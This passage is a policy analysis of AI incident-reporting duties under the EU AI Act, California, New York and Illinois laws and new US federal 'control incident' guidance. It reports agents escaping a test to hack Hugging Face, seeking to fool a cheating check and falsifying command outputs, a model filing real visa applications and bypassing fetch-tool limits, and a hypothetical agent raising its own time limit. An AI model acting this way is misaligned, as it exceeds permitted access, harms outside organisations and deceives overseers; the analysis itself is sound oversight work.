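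The provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must then investigate, and until it has told the authority, it may not change the system in a way that could affect a later search for causes. This last rule protects the kind of evidence that summaries leave out. In the invented case of the supplier's accounts, it would have stopped the developer from changing the agent's permissions before anyone outside could see what they had been.

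The causal link is the weak point because the hospital's staff saw the patient but may have no access to the system's logs, while the provider has technical records but did not see the patient. If the provider concludes too early that the staff were at fault, its duty to report may never arise. The hospital's direct notice to the authority is a useful check on this, but only if someone at the hospital recognises the event as a serious incident.

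### A separate duty for general-purpose models

OpenAI's agents were not a high-risk product, so Article 73 has little bearing on the July break-in. The relevant provision is Article 55, which applies to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning the most powerful ones. They must track and document serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. Where appropriate, they must also report to national authorities.

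Article 55 covers AI *models*, but it uses the term "serious incident", which Article 3(49) defines for AI *systems*. A model becomes part of a system when someone connects it to tools, instructions and a place to run. The agents in the July test had all of these, so they probably qualify as systems. But Freshfields notes that the Commission's draft guidance does not cover Article 55, so the AI Office could interpret "serious harm to property" differently for a model than a national authority would for a hospital's triage system.

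The Act gives no number of days for these reports. The deadlines come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that OpenAI signed in 2025. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists them:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model);
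- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of fundamental rights.

The company updates its report every four weeks. If it lacks some information at the start, it says what is missing so that readers don't mistake an unknown for something that did not happen.

The five-day category does not match any of the Act's four harms. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models also treat cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but Fischer and Presta point out that those guidelines are not binding. In practice, a company that follows the Code will report some events that a company reading only the Act might leave out.

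The Code also deals with near misses, a term the Act does not use. Hennis (2026) notes in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that companies use them to identify risks, and that they can be a reason to update the report on a model or to reassess the company's whole safety framework. But the commitment to report concerns serious incidents, so a developer's internal files may hold many near misses that the AI Office will see only if it asks.

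### California's four limbs

Sidhu and colleagues quote SB 53's definition. A critical safety incident is any of the following:

- **Model weights:** someone accesses, changes or copies out a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- **Catastrophe:** a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- **Loss of control:** the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
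- **Deception:** a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

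The qualifiers exclude many incidents. Under SB 53, for example, a developer would not have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights if nobody was hurt, even though it could never get the stolen copy back. Under the EU Code, it would have to report the same theft within five days.

Only the deception part of the definition can apply before any harm occurs. It is also the hardest part to apply, because deciding whether an event shows "materially increased" catastrophic risk requires comparing two risks that nobody can measure well.

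Developers have 15 days to report an event to the California Office of Emergency Services. If the event poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

The narrow definition fits poorly with the law's purpose. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains that SB 53 is meant to produce evidence about AI risks for later policy. The law lets companies design their own safety practices and gives government ways to check their claims. The report concludes that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. A definition that requires an injury will mostly produce evidence after it would have been most useful.

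### New York, Illinois and the 72-hour deadline

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally tied safety incidents to "critical harm", which meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The final version uses California's term and wording instead. Illinois's SB 315 uses essentially the same definition, according to Fischer and Presta.

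The change made New York's law stricter in one respect and looser in another. The loss-of-control part of the definition now covers an event that injures one person, even if it has no link to mass harm. But the earlier bill also covered certain events that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, including a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. The July break-in might have met that test, although officials would still have had to decide whether it showed an increased risk of harm on that scale.

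A shared definition makes records from the three states easier to compare. But New York and Illinois allow 72 hours for a report and California allows 15 days, so two accurate reports of the same event could contain different facts.

OpenAI learned on 20 July that its agents were responsible for the July break-in. If the duty had applied from that day, a 72-hour report would have been due on 23 July and a 15-day report on 4 August. The 72-hour report would have come before OpenAI added the four outside accounts to its public disclosure, and both would have come weeks before the longer reports by OpenAI and METR. A short deadline is valuable if the recipient can still limit the damage. For learning about causes, the EU Code's cycle of updates is more useful than any single deadline.

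### Which duties apply in December 2026

EU negotiators agreed on 6 May 2026 on amendments to simplify the AI Act's implementation (Council of the EU, *Letter sent to the European Parliament*, 2026). The amendments postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The earlier date covers the sensitive uses that the Act lists, and the later one covers AI in regulated products. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, gives the December 2027 date for one of the deployer duties, an assessment of effects on fundamental rights.

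Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, so its reporting duty appears to have no practical effect until those dates. The Commission's draft guidance, written before the change, still gives August 2026 as the duty's start date. A hospital that relied on the guidance alone would think the duty was already in force. The dates for Article 55 did not change, so it has applied since August 2025 and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026.

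| | EU, high-risk systems | EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | California | New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Serious incident | Serious incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident, in essentially the same form |
| Who reports | The system's provider, with notice from the deployer | The model's provider | The frontier developer | The frontier developer |
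| First recipient | National market surveillance authority | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | State authorities |
| Deadline | 2, 10 or 15 days | "Without undue delay"; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| In effect | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Since August 2025 | Since January 2026 | From the start of 2027 |

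Under current law, only the EU's Article 55 and California's SB 53 could have required OpenAI to report an event like the July break-in. Fischer and Presta write that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report such breakouts.

### The break-in, limb by limb

| Limb | What happened in July | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| EU: death or serious harm to health | No reported injuries | No |
| EU: serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers until the company cut them off | Very unlikely |
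| EU: breach of obligations protecting fundamental rights | Agents reached private data; Hugging Face was still checking for effects on customers when it published its first account | Depends on the data |
| EU: serious harm to property or the environment | Agents copied four private code repositories and took credentials | Arguable |
| California: model weights | The known losses were credentials, data and code, and nobody was hurt | No |
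| California: catastrophe | Harm far below the law's scale | No |
| California: loss of control | Agents got out of the test environment, but nobody was hurt | No |
| California: deception | Agents looked for ways to fool the scorer, and some falsified the output of commands | Arguable |

It is unclear whether the incident meets the EU's property limb. Copying code leaves the original in place, and a company can replace stolen credentials, so the harm may look small and temporary. But a private repository is valuable partly because it is private, and nobody can restore that privacy once a copy has left. The draft guidance includes permanence as a factor but does not specify which of these losses to measure. The fundamental rights limb depends mainly on whether the data included personal details. If it did, EU data protection law might apply, and the protection of personal data is a fundamental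 right.

The loss-of-control part of California's definition covers only events in which someone is injured. It excludes an event in which agents leave their test environment and attack another company without injuring anyone, though most people would call that a loss of control.

Under the deception limb, the agents' search for ways around a cheating check and the false command outputs that METR found could both count as deceptive techniques. The exception for evaluations probably does not apply, because ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, not deception of the developer. But OpenAI says the tampering never affected the logs that its monitors ultimately see, which would weaken the claim that the agents subverted its monitoring. Someone would also have to show a material increase in the risk of a catastrophe.

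California's conclusion is reasonable given this wording, though another official could have reached a different one. Timing is also a problem, because the best public evidence of deception appeared on 26 August, more than three weeks after a 15-day deadline would have passed. A developer may need a full investigation to learn whether it already had a duty to report when the investigation began.

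Commentators disagree about whether the EU AI Act required the break-in to be reported. Fischer and Presta write that the Act's definition "arguably wouldn't cover" it, because it led to none of the four harms. They link those words to an article on the legal site Lawfare, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026). But according to its subtitle, the break-in "was reportable under the EU AI Act, but future incidents may not be". The citation could therefore mislead readers about the article's position.

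The two positions may differ less than they seem to, because an event can fall outside a strict reading of the Act's four harms and still be reportable if cybersecurity breaches count, as they do in the Code and the Commission's guidelines. On balance, OpenAI had good reason to report the July event, since it had signed the Code and "cyberattacks" describes the event far better than any of the four harms does.

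### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

Even a clear case of harm might fall outside Article 55 if the model was not yet on the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary by Zhang Ying, sets out the argument in steps:

1. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.
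2. A provider is someone who places a model on the market under its own name or trademark.
3. Placing on the market means first making the model available for distribution or use in the EU.
4. The duties of providers, including serious incident reports, therefore presuppose a model that is already on the market.

On this reading, Article 55 would not cover the research model in the July test, which OpenAI used only internally. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, raised the same doubt on the day OpenAI published its technical report. But the test also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available. The exclusion could therefore apply to some agents in a single attack and not others, and the reporting duty might depend on which model ran each agent, which an outside victim such as Hugging Face would have no way of knowing.

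Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, takes the opposite view, that models never released to the public may still fall under the Act. The Commission has not published a decision that settles the question. The exclusion makes sense for a student's prototype that never leaves a laptop, but it is harder to justify for a model that has broken into someone else's servers, because that model puts outsiders at risk whether or not the developer has started selling it.

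### What regulators did next

The AI Office has now dealt with three OpenAI events, and their paperwork differs. OpenAI notified the Office of the Hugging Face break-in and filed a serious incident report about a dormant German wiki that its agents had taken over. A Commission spokesperson confirmed the report in September but did not give its date or say which article of the Act it was filed under. Hennis finds the wiki hard to fit into any of the four harms. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI filed no formal report on an incident known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company.

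A count of serious incident reports would therefore include the wiki and omit RubyGems, regardless of which was more serious. The count depends on how willing companies are to file as well as on how their models behave. To encourage filing, the Code states that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing". This makes cautious reporting easier, but it also means that a company may file a "serious incident report" without anyone having judged the event to be a serious incident.

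Accounts of the AI Office's response to the Hugging Face event also vary. In a passage about OpenAI's incident report, Fischer and Presta write that the Office judged the company's "disclosure" insufficient. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, gives a fuller account, in which OpenAI and Anthropic had both handed over documents *voluntarily*, and the Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The difference affects whether OpenAI may have broken the law, because a poor incident report might breach Article 55, whereas insufficient voluntary documents only give a regulator a reason to ask for more.

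Both articles rely on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating the two companies over agents that had hacked outside organisations. In Anthropic's case, a model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations.

The Commission had begun to use its powers before then. An implementing regulation on model evaluations and fines took effect on 10 August. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, it covers access to models, independent experts and a company's right to respond to preliminary findings. On 29 August Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, confirmed that the AI Office had sent requests for information to several developers of the most advanced models. She later said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring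 of how models are used. On 9 October the Commission's panel of independent scientists met to discuss loss-of-control incidents, the difficulty of monitoring models, and AI systems that improve themselves.

In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic more questions. According to Uuk, it wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. Unless the Commission defines what counts as one incident, OpenAI could report one, counting the break-in, or about 700, counting the agents.

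*EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the AI Office could open formal proceedings that month, though the decision may slip into January. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A decision could show how the Commission interprets "serious incident" and whether it thinks the Act covers internal tests.

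California is reconsidering its rules in response. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told the local news site Mission Local that Governor Gavin Newsom should have accepted an earlier, broader bill (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI itself asked the state to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules that revive parts of the vetoed bill (CalMatters, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

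### How much should companies have to report?

GovAI wants mandatory reporting extended to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Its main evidence is that the public learned of recent breakouts from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies that agents had breached, and AI developers that chose to disclose them. Several jurisdictions already had mandatory reporting, but it did not reveal these events.

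Voluntary disclosure has also been slow and uneven. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached the government's Medicare statistics portal, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test. Soares (2026) notes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all reported such escapes from testing. If the law excluded testing, it would miss some of the most worrying failures these companies have seen.

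Near misses matter because harm depends partly on luck. The same agent, with the same stolen password, might reach a worthless test account one day and a hospital's records the next. If a law required reports only after harm, it would cover only the second event, though both reveal the same weakness.

Defenders of narrower duties also have reasonable concerns. A developer needs to know in advance what it must report, especially when a mistake could lead to a large fine, and "near miss" is even harder to define than "serious incident". The OECD's experts gave up on separating near misses from other hazards for that reason. Broader duties could also produce too many reports. Sidhu and colleagues describe how large numbers of automated alerts already burden the people who sort them. If every agent that joined the July attack counted as a separate near miss, that event alone would have produced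 about 700 reports, and a small office could overlook an important one.

Broader reporting duties may also encourage companies to look less closely for incidents. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, warn that New York's law already gives some organisations an incentive to avoid reporting. They recommend making reports less burdensome to file and setting strong conflict-of-interest standards. GovAI suggests pilot "safe harbour" schemes, which would give companies some legal protection for early and candid reports. The protection would need limits, since a company could otherwise use an early report to escape responsibility for careless testing.

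On the evidence so far, the case for including internal testing is strong, because other people's systems have already been affected and the exclusion depends on whether a model is on the market, which is a weak indicator of danger. The case for including near misses is good but less settled. Much of the objection concerns vague definitions and repeated filings. Lawmakers could reduce both problems with a trigger that people can check, such as "an agent gained access to an outside organisation's system without permission", and one report for each connected series of events. The July break-in would meet that test without anyone having to estimate its harm or the risk of a catastrophe. Less serious events could go into a periodic summary, in keeping with the Code's distinction between tracking and reporting.

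Even that would leave a gap, because developers cannot report what they do not see. Matias and Zhang point out that anyone can run an open-weight model, one whose weights are public, without the developer's knowledge. In June, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that such models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads between devices. New York's law identifies frontier models by the money and computing power used to train them, so it may not cover a small model with dangerous tools. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to extend across the whole deployment supply chain, and risk criteria to include a system's autonomy, its tools and where it operates.

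## New federal terms in the United States: "control incident" and "super intelligence"

The state and EU laws mostly require companies to report an event only after it has done serious harm. In October 2026, three US agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA) instead based their ten voluntary practices on the *control incident*, a term that can apply to a harmless event inside a developer's own test computers. The agencies write "SI control incident" because President Trump had just ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

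Of the two terms, only "control incident" names something that had no name before. "Super intelligence" is a second name for an existing technology, and researchers were already using the term to mean something else.

### What makes an event a control incident

A control incident is an event in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise limits set by their operator. The limits can be any policies, controls or security measures, "explicit or implicit", that serve to define the agent's task or ensure human oversight. The event can happen during development, evaluation or ordinary use, and it counts even if it affects nobody outside the company.

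The July break-in suggests why a term like "control incident" is useful. When OpenAI's staff came across the agents' message board on 27 June, they had no agreed category that would have marked it as urgent. Under the federal definition, they could have recorded it as a control incident that day, two weeks before agents got into Hugging Face's servers.

"Uninstructed" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. An action counts as instructed if either the operator or an adversary directed it. The agencies give two examples of adversarial direction. One is a prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in something the agent will read, such as a web page, and the agent obeys it. The other is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that somebody deliberately built into the model. Since someone directed the agent in both cases, the agencies do not treat its behaviour as the primary cause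 of a control incident.

Hoefer defends this distinction by arguing that tricking a system and having one misbehave without being told to are very different events, even though they can produce similar headlines. They also require different repairs. After an injection, investigators look for an attacker and block the route the text took. If there was no attacker, they have to examine the model's training, its permissions and the design of the task.

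The drawback is that someone has to find the cause of the event before naming it. The hostile text may be gone from the web page by the time anyone looks. A developer that cannot explain its agent's behaviour also has a mild incentive to suspect an injection, since that would exclude the event from the category.

Messages between agents are harder to classify. In July, hundreds of agents joined the attack after reading notes that other agents had left. If those notes count as coming from an "adversarial source", most of the agents were following instructions. The agencies probably did not intend this reading, because their definition covers groups of agents acting together, but an explicit rule about such messages would settle the question.

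### How it differs from a cybersecurity incident

US law already defines a cybersecurity incident as an occurrence that actually or imminently jeopardises information or a computer system without lawful authority, or that violates or imminently threatens to violate laws, security policies or acceptable use policies. NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish a control incident by its *source*, which is an AI system, and a cybersecurity incident by its *target*, which is a computer system or the information on it.

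One event can be both, as the Hugging Face break-in was. But an agent can also exceed its limits without attacking any computer. The agencies mention agents that move physical machinery, contact outsiders or make payments without authorisation. A security team that watched only for intrusions could miss all of these.

Control incidents and cybersecurity incidents may overlap more than the contrast between source and target implies. If a company's acceptable use policy requires agents to stay within their assigned tasks, almost every control incident there will violate that policy and so also count as a cybersecurity incident. An imminent threat counts as a full cybersecurity incident, whereas an imminent risk of a control incident is only a near miss. A company that logs both kinds on one form could therefore enter the same close call as an incident in one column and a near miss in the next.

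### Near misses and severity

A control near miss is an occurrence that did not result in a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". Suppose an agent tries to open a folder of passwords and finds it locked. The agent has compromised nothing, but it might try the same thing on a folder that somebody forgot to lock.

A federal near miss is an event that almost broke a limit, whereas the OECD's near miss is an event that almost caused harm. If an agent gets out of its test environment and an engineer stops it before it touches anything outside, the OECD would classify the event as a hazard, while the US agencies would probably count it as a full control incident. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a near miss is an event that almost became a *serious* incident. Adding up near misses from American and European files would produce a meaningless total,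 even if every company reported honestly.

"Reasonably foreseeable" could also cover a great deal. The same agencies advise developers to design their security assuming that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". A developer that follows this advice can foresee a control incident wherever it finds a badly set permission. The word "occurrence" limits this somewhat, since it implies that something must happen, but people could argue over whether setting a permission badly is itself an occurrence.

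The agencies leave a common severity score to future work and for now advise each organisation to set up its own scoring for incidents and near misses. They also note that some of their practices may or may not apply depending on severity, so a company's own scale may affect how much of the guidance it follows. It was probably sensible not to base a national scale on a few months of cases, but this means each developer will have its own scale by the time a common one arrives. Until then, developers could help their readers by publishing the scale along with the score.

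### Three events under the definition

Anthropic's model submitted real visa applications when it should have been filling in a practice copy of the form. It submitted one in May and 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). Nobody had asked the model to use the live site, and no attacker was involved. The task was limited to the practice copy, and the model went beyond it. Hoefer concludes that the episode "looks a lot like" a control incident, which seems right, provided the action was significant.

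Hoefer writes that none of the applications were processed. EconoTimes reports only that none had been processed *when discovered*, which also shows that somebody had to find them first. Both statements are true if the State Department stopped all the applications at that point, as it may well have done.

Suppose a criminal uses a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get a model past its safeguards, to make an agent break into a company's payroll system and steal bank details. Because an adversary directed the agent, this is a cybersecurity incident and not a control incident. If the agent then deletes the company's backups, which the criminal never mentioned, that step could be uninstructed, so one intrusion could contain both kinds of incident.

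Other parts of the government still want reports of jailbreaks. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials, has told developers to disclose incidents involving their models immediately. Hoefer describes the task force's remit as covering breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, is responsible for designing the reporting process. A company could truthfully report no control incidents to NIST for a month in which it owed the task force several reports.

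Suppose a laboratory test allows an agent two hours. The agent finds the file that holds the time limit, changes the 2 to 20 and keeps working. An engineer notices the next morning, and nobody outside the laboratory is affected. The agent defeated an explicit control without being told to, so this is a control incident if changing its own time limit is significant. Neither California's law nor the EU's would require a report.

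NIST published its report on the May workshop, Internal Report 8621, on 2 November. The announcement uses a third federal term, "SI incidents", which it describes as including cyberattacks on AI systems and harms from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. This term is broader than "control incident" because it includes attacks and misuse. It may also be narrower, because the announcement refers to *harms* from unintended actions, and a control incident need not harm anyone.

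| Event | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? | "SI incident" in NIST's announcement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 visa applications on a live site | Probably, if significant | Doubtful, as the department reported no compromise of its systems | Unclear, as there was little harm |
| Jailbroken agent steals bank details | No, because an adversary directed it | Yes | Yes |
| Agent extends its own time limit in a laboratory | Yes, if significant | Yes, if it broke a security policy | Unclear, as there was no harm |

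### "Significant" and "implicit"

The agencies define "uninstructed" but not "significant", so two honest readers could disagree widely about whether the visa episode, as Anthropic recorded it, was significant. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the model as "submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have". It omits the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Anthropic judges that the cases it found had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the hacking incidents it had reported in July and September.

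The model sent 20 false applications to a government department, so a reader who judges significance by the action could call this a control incident, even though one who judges it by results might not. Judging by the action fits the definition better, because the agencies state that an incident need not affect anyone outside and list the degree of impact as a factor in how *severe* an incident is. A small impact should therefore lower the severity score, but the event should still count. The word "significant" must exclude some actions, but the definition gives no example of one.

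Readers could also disagree about "implicit". A strict reader could object that nobody had told Anthropic's model to stay off the live site. A more generous reader would answer that the practice copy made the limit obvious, just as a trainee who receives a practice form knows not to file a real one. The comparison is persuasive here, but other cases are less clear. Anthropic also reports that Claude used URL-shortening services, which replace a long web address with a short one, to get around limits in the tool it uses to fetch web pages. The model compromised a control if Anthropic had set those limits to keep it away from certain sites, but if they were a technical quirk, it found a clever way to do its job. The commands in the log would be identical in both cases, and only the person who set up the tool would know which it was.

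The agencies could have avoided such arguments by counting only explicit limits, but then an operator that wrote few rules would have had few incidents. Including implicit limits removes the incentive to write few rules, but it requires some judgement in hindsight. One of the ten practices recommends instructions that clearly identify an agent's task and any restrictions, which would leave fewer limits to dispute afterwards. A report that quoted the agent's instructions would also let an outsider judge what they implied.

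### A co-author's shorter version

Within days, the NSA, one of the agencies that had written the definition, summarised it differently. Its press release of 20 October described control incidents as significant agent actions that have "real-world impacts" and fall "outside of the user's intent" (NSA, 2026).

The summary's phrase "real-world impacts" adds a condition that the full definition rules out, and it would probably exclude the agent that extends its own time limit. It also makes Anthropic's statement that the visa episode had "minimal real-world impact" more important. The phrase "outside of the user's intent" makes a less obvious change. A prompt injection is outside the user's intent, so the summary seems to include events that the full definition excludes.

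The summary also refers to a "user" where the definition refers to an "operator". In a laboratory these may be the same person. In a hospital, the operator might be the IT department and the user a clerk who asks the agent to open a colleague's medical record. If the agent opened it, it would be acting within the user's intent but against the operator's limits. This is not a control incident under the summary, but it might be one under the full definition, because the instruction came from neither the operator nor an adversarial source, unless the clerk counts as an adversary. The agencies probably did not have such cases in mind, but deployers will encounter them more often than escaped agents.

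All three of NSA's examples concern computer security: unsanctioned network activity, moving data out and breaking into systems. The press release doesn't mention that a payment or a movement of machinery can also qualify. It links to the full document, but a compliance officer could easily copy the release's sentence into a company policy, because NSA co-wrote the document and the sentence reads like a definition.

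Several similar terms now describe agents that do something unwanted. Anthropic writes "unintended", the agencies write "uninstructed" and NSA writes "outside of the user's intent". Brennen (2026), in slides for In-Q-Tel, a technology investor that works with US intelligence agencies, calls incidents without an attacker "unintentional". By that definition, 95% of 169 incidents reported in the media between 1988 and 2021 were unintentional, which is a good reason to look beyond cyberattacks. But these were not necessarily all control incidents, because Brennen's category includes discrimination and user error, which need not involve an agent breaking any limit.

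"Loss of control" is a related term with a much higher threshold. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) uses it for situations where human oversight fails to adequately constrain a general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. A journalist who shortened "control incident" to "loss of control" would be describing 20 incomplete forms as something close to a national emergency.

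### The order of 29 September

On 29 September, Trump signed the order that the federal term "SI" comes from, which the White House published as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Under its central sentence, quoted in Free Press Journal's *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'* (2026), the executive branch must use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" and "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms in any applicable setting. The rule covers letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits.

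Existing statutes, regulations, contracts, grants and earlier documents stay as they are. The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the change does not alter which technologies federal law covers. For now, “Super Intelligence” has the same definition as artificial intelligence in existing US law, which is a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. The new term in federal documents therefore very likely covers even a spam filter.

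According to the order, the name is changing because today's leading systems do much more than imitate or automate parts of human intelligence, and because they open up new work in science and medicine. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, adds that Trump told the UN General Assembly that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. The old name dates from computer scientist John McCarthy's 1955 proposal for a research workshop at Dartmouth College. Before signing, Trump polled his followers on Truth Social, where 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence". The order mentions no other consultation.

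The argument about capabilities has some merit, but it supports renaming only the most capable systems, and the order renames all of them. McCarthy chose the name "artificial intelligence" before any such systems existed, and the best current ones do things that no person can do. Guy Zidkia, the chief executive of the company mylo AI, told Newsweek that the new term reflects a shift already under way towards more versatile systems. But because "SI" also covers spam filters, the October guidance has to use the phrases "frontier SI industry" and "highly capable SI agents" to refer to the strongest systems.

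### The missing legal definition

The borrowed definition was meant to be temporary. The order gave Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of super intelligence, including possible changes to the statutory definition of AI.

There is no public sign that Kratsios met the 28 November deadline for the proposal. On 8 November, Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), a dated log of the change, still listed the proposal as due. On 6 December, Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026) still gave the borrowed definition as the order's meaning of the term.

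Kratsios may have missed the deadline, or the proposal could exist without anyone outside the White House having seen it, if he had to send it only to the President. Inside the Suits reports that it goes to the President, while Free Press Journal reports that it goes to Congress. In either case, Congress would have to pass the proposal before the statutory definition changed.

### The older meaning of superintelligence

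Before the order, people in the field used "superintelligence", usually as one word, for something that did not yet exist. Zidkia defines it as intelligence that surpasses the best human minds across virtually every field. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, used the word in this sense when he warned that people might not keep control of a system 1,000 times more capable than they are.

Readers who know the older sense of "superintelligence" are likely to think a "super intelligence control incident" means that a machine more intelligent than all of humanity has escaped control, when the event may be an agent that changed its own time limit. The order writes the term as two capitalised words, which helps careful readers of print, but the difference is lost in speech and in many search boxes.

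The confusion matters most in proposals to ban superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. The bill uses the older sense of the word, but under the executive order's definition, a ban on superintelligence would cover spam filters and hospital triage systems. A voter who saw both terms in the news might read the bill that way, but a court would not, because an executive order cannot redefine the words of a statute.

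Political statements have also become harder to compare. In November, Trump wrote of being "100% in favor of Super Intelligence (SI)". In early December, Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence. Although the two disagree about a good deal, someone who supports AI in general but opposes machines that surpass people at everything could agree with both statements.

Other officials have refused the new term. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government calls it. Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would do the same, except for frontier models at or near superintelligence. Federal staff now have no separate short term for superintelligence in that older sense. Wiley is concerned that federal terms may diverge from those in state laws, international standards and companies' compliance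 programmes. A developer in California may already have to describe the same system as "AI" to the state and "SI" to the federal government.

### Finding records on both sides of the change

Giella found that federal agencies had mostly complied, with exceptions at some of the largest. A State Department page calls an economic security programme its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" but uses "AI" four times further down. The Energy Department announced 12 research projects to advance super intelligence, half of which have "AI" in their names.

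None of this breaks the order, which sets no date for the switch and leaves earlier documents alone. The Energy Department told its staff on 14 October that they need not update content already published, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Pledges to Ban ‘AI’ Term, While Existing Order Covers Federal Agencies* (2026). But mixed use can mislead. Lawyers learn to suspect that a change of word signals a change of meaning, so one who saw both terms on one page might look for a distinction between ordinary AI and the "super" kind, though none currently exists.

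The bigger problem is that the new term makes related documents harder to find. NIST held its workshop on 14 May, four months before the order. Slides dated for a NIST workshop that day are titled *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), but NIST's November report is about "SI Incident Management". A search for only "AI incident" or only "SI incident" could therefore miss one of the two documents. Someone who read only the report might also think that 400 people had met in May to discuss superintelligence. "SI" is an especially awkward search term at NIST because the agency also maintains measurement standards, and scientists use "SI" for the International System of Units.

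The White House has also applied the new name to earlier policies. Its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the order refers to a "National Super Intelligence Policy Framework" from March 2026, as Inside the Suits noticed, and to the previous administration's "SI policies", but it keeps the original title of "America's AI Action Plan". A researcher who searched for the March framework under its new name would be using a term that nobody in government used at the time.

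When Inside the Suits checked AI.gov on 2 October, the site used "AI" 45 times and never used "Super Intelligence". By 29 October, its title was "SI.gov" and it no longer used "AI". Counting federal pages by term over that autumn would therefore make interest in "AI incidents" appear to collapse and "SI incidents" appear to be a new subject.

A list of equivalent terms would fix most of this, because only the label has changed so far. An archivist could tag every document with both names and the date of the order. Elon Musk used both names three days after the signing, in a post that began "Super Intelligence (fka AI)", where "fka" means "formerly known as". Federal agencies may find this harder to do, because the order directs them not to acknowledge the old term. If Congress later adopts a narrower definition of super intelligence, the list will also need the date of that change, because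 the two names will no longer cover the same systems.

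## Public incident databases and their competing categories

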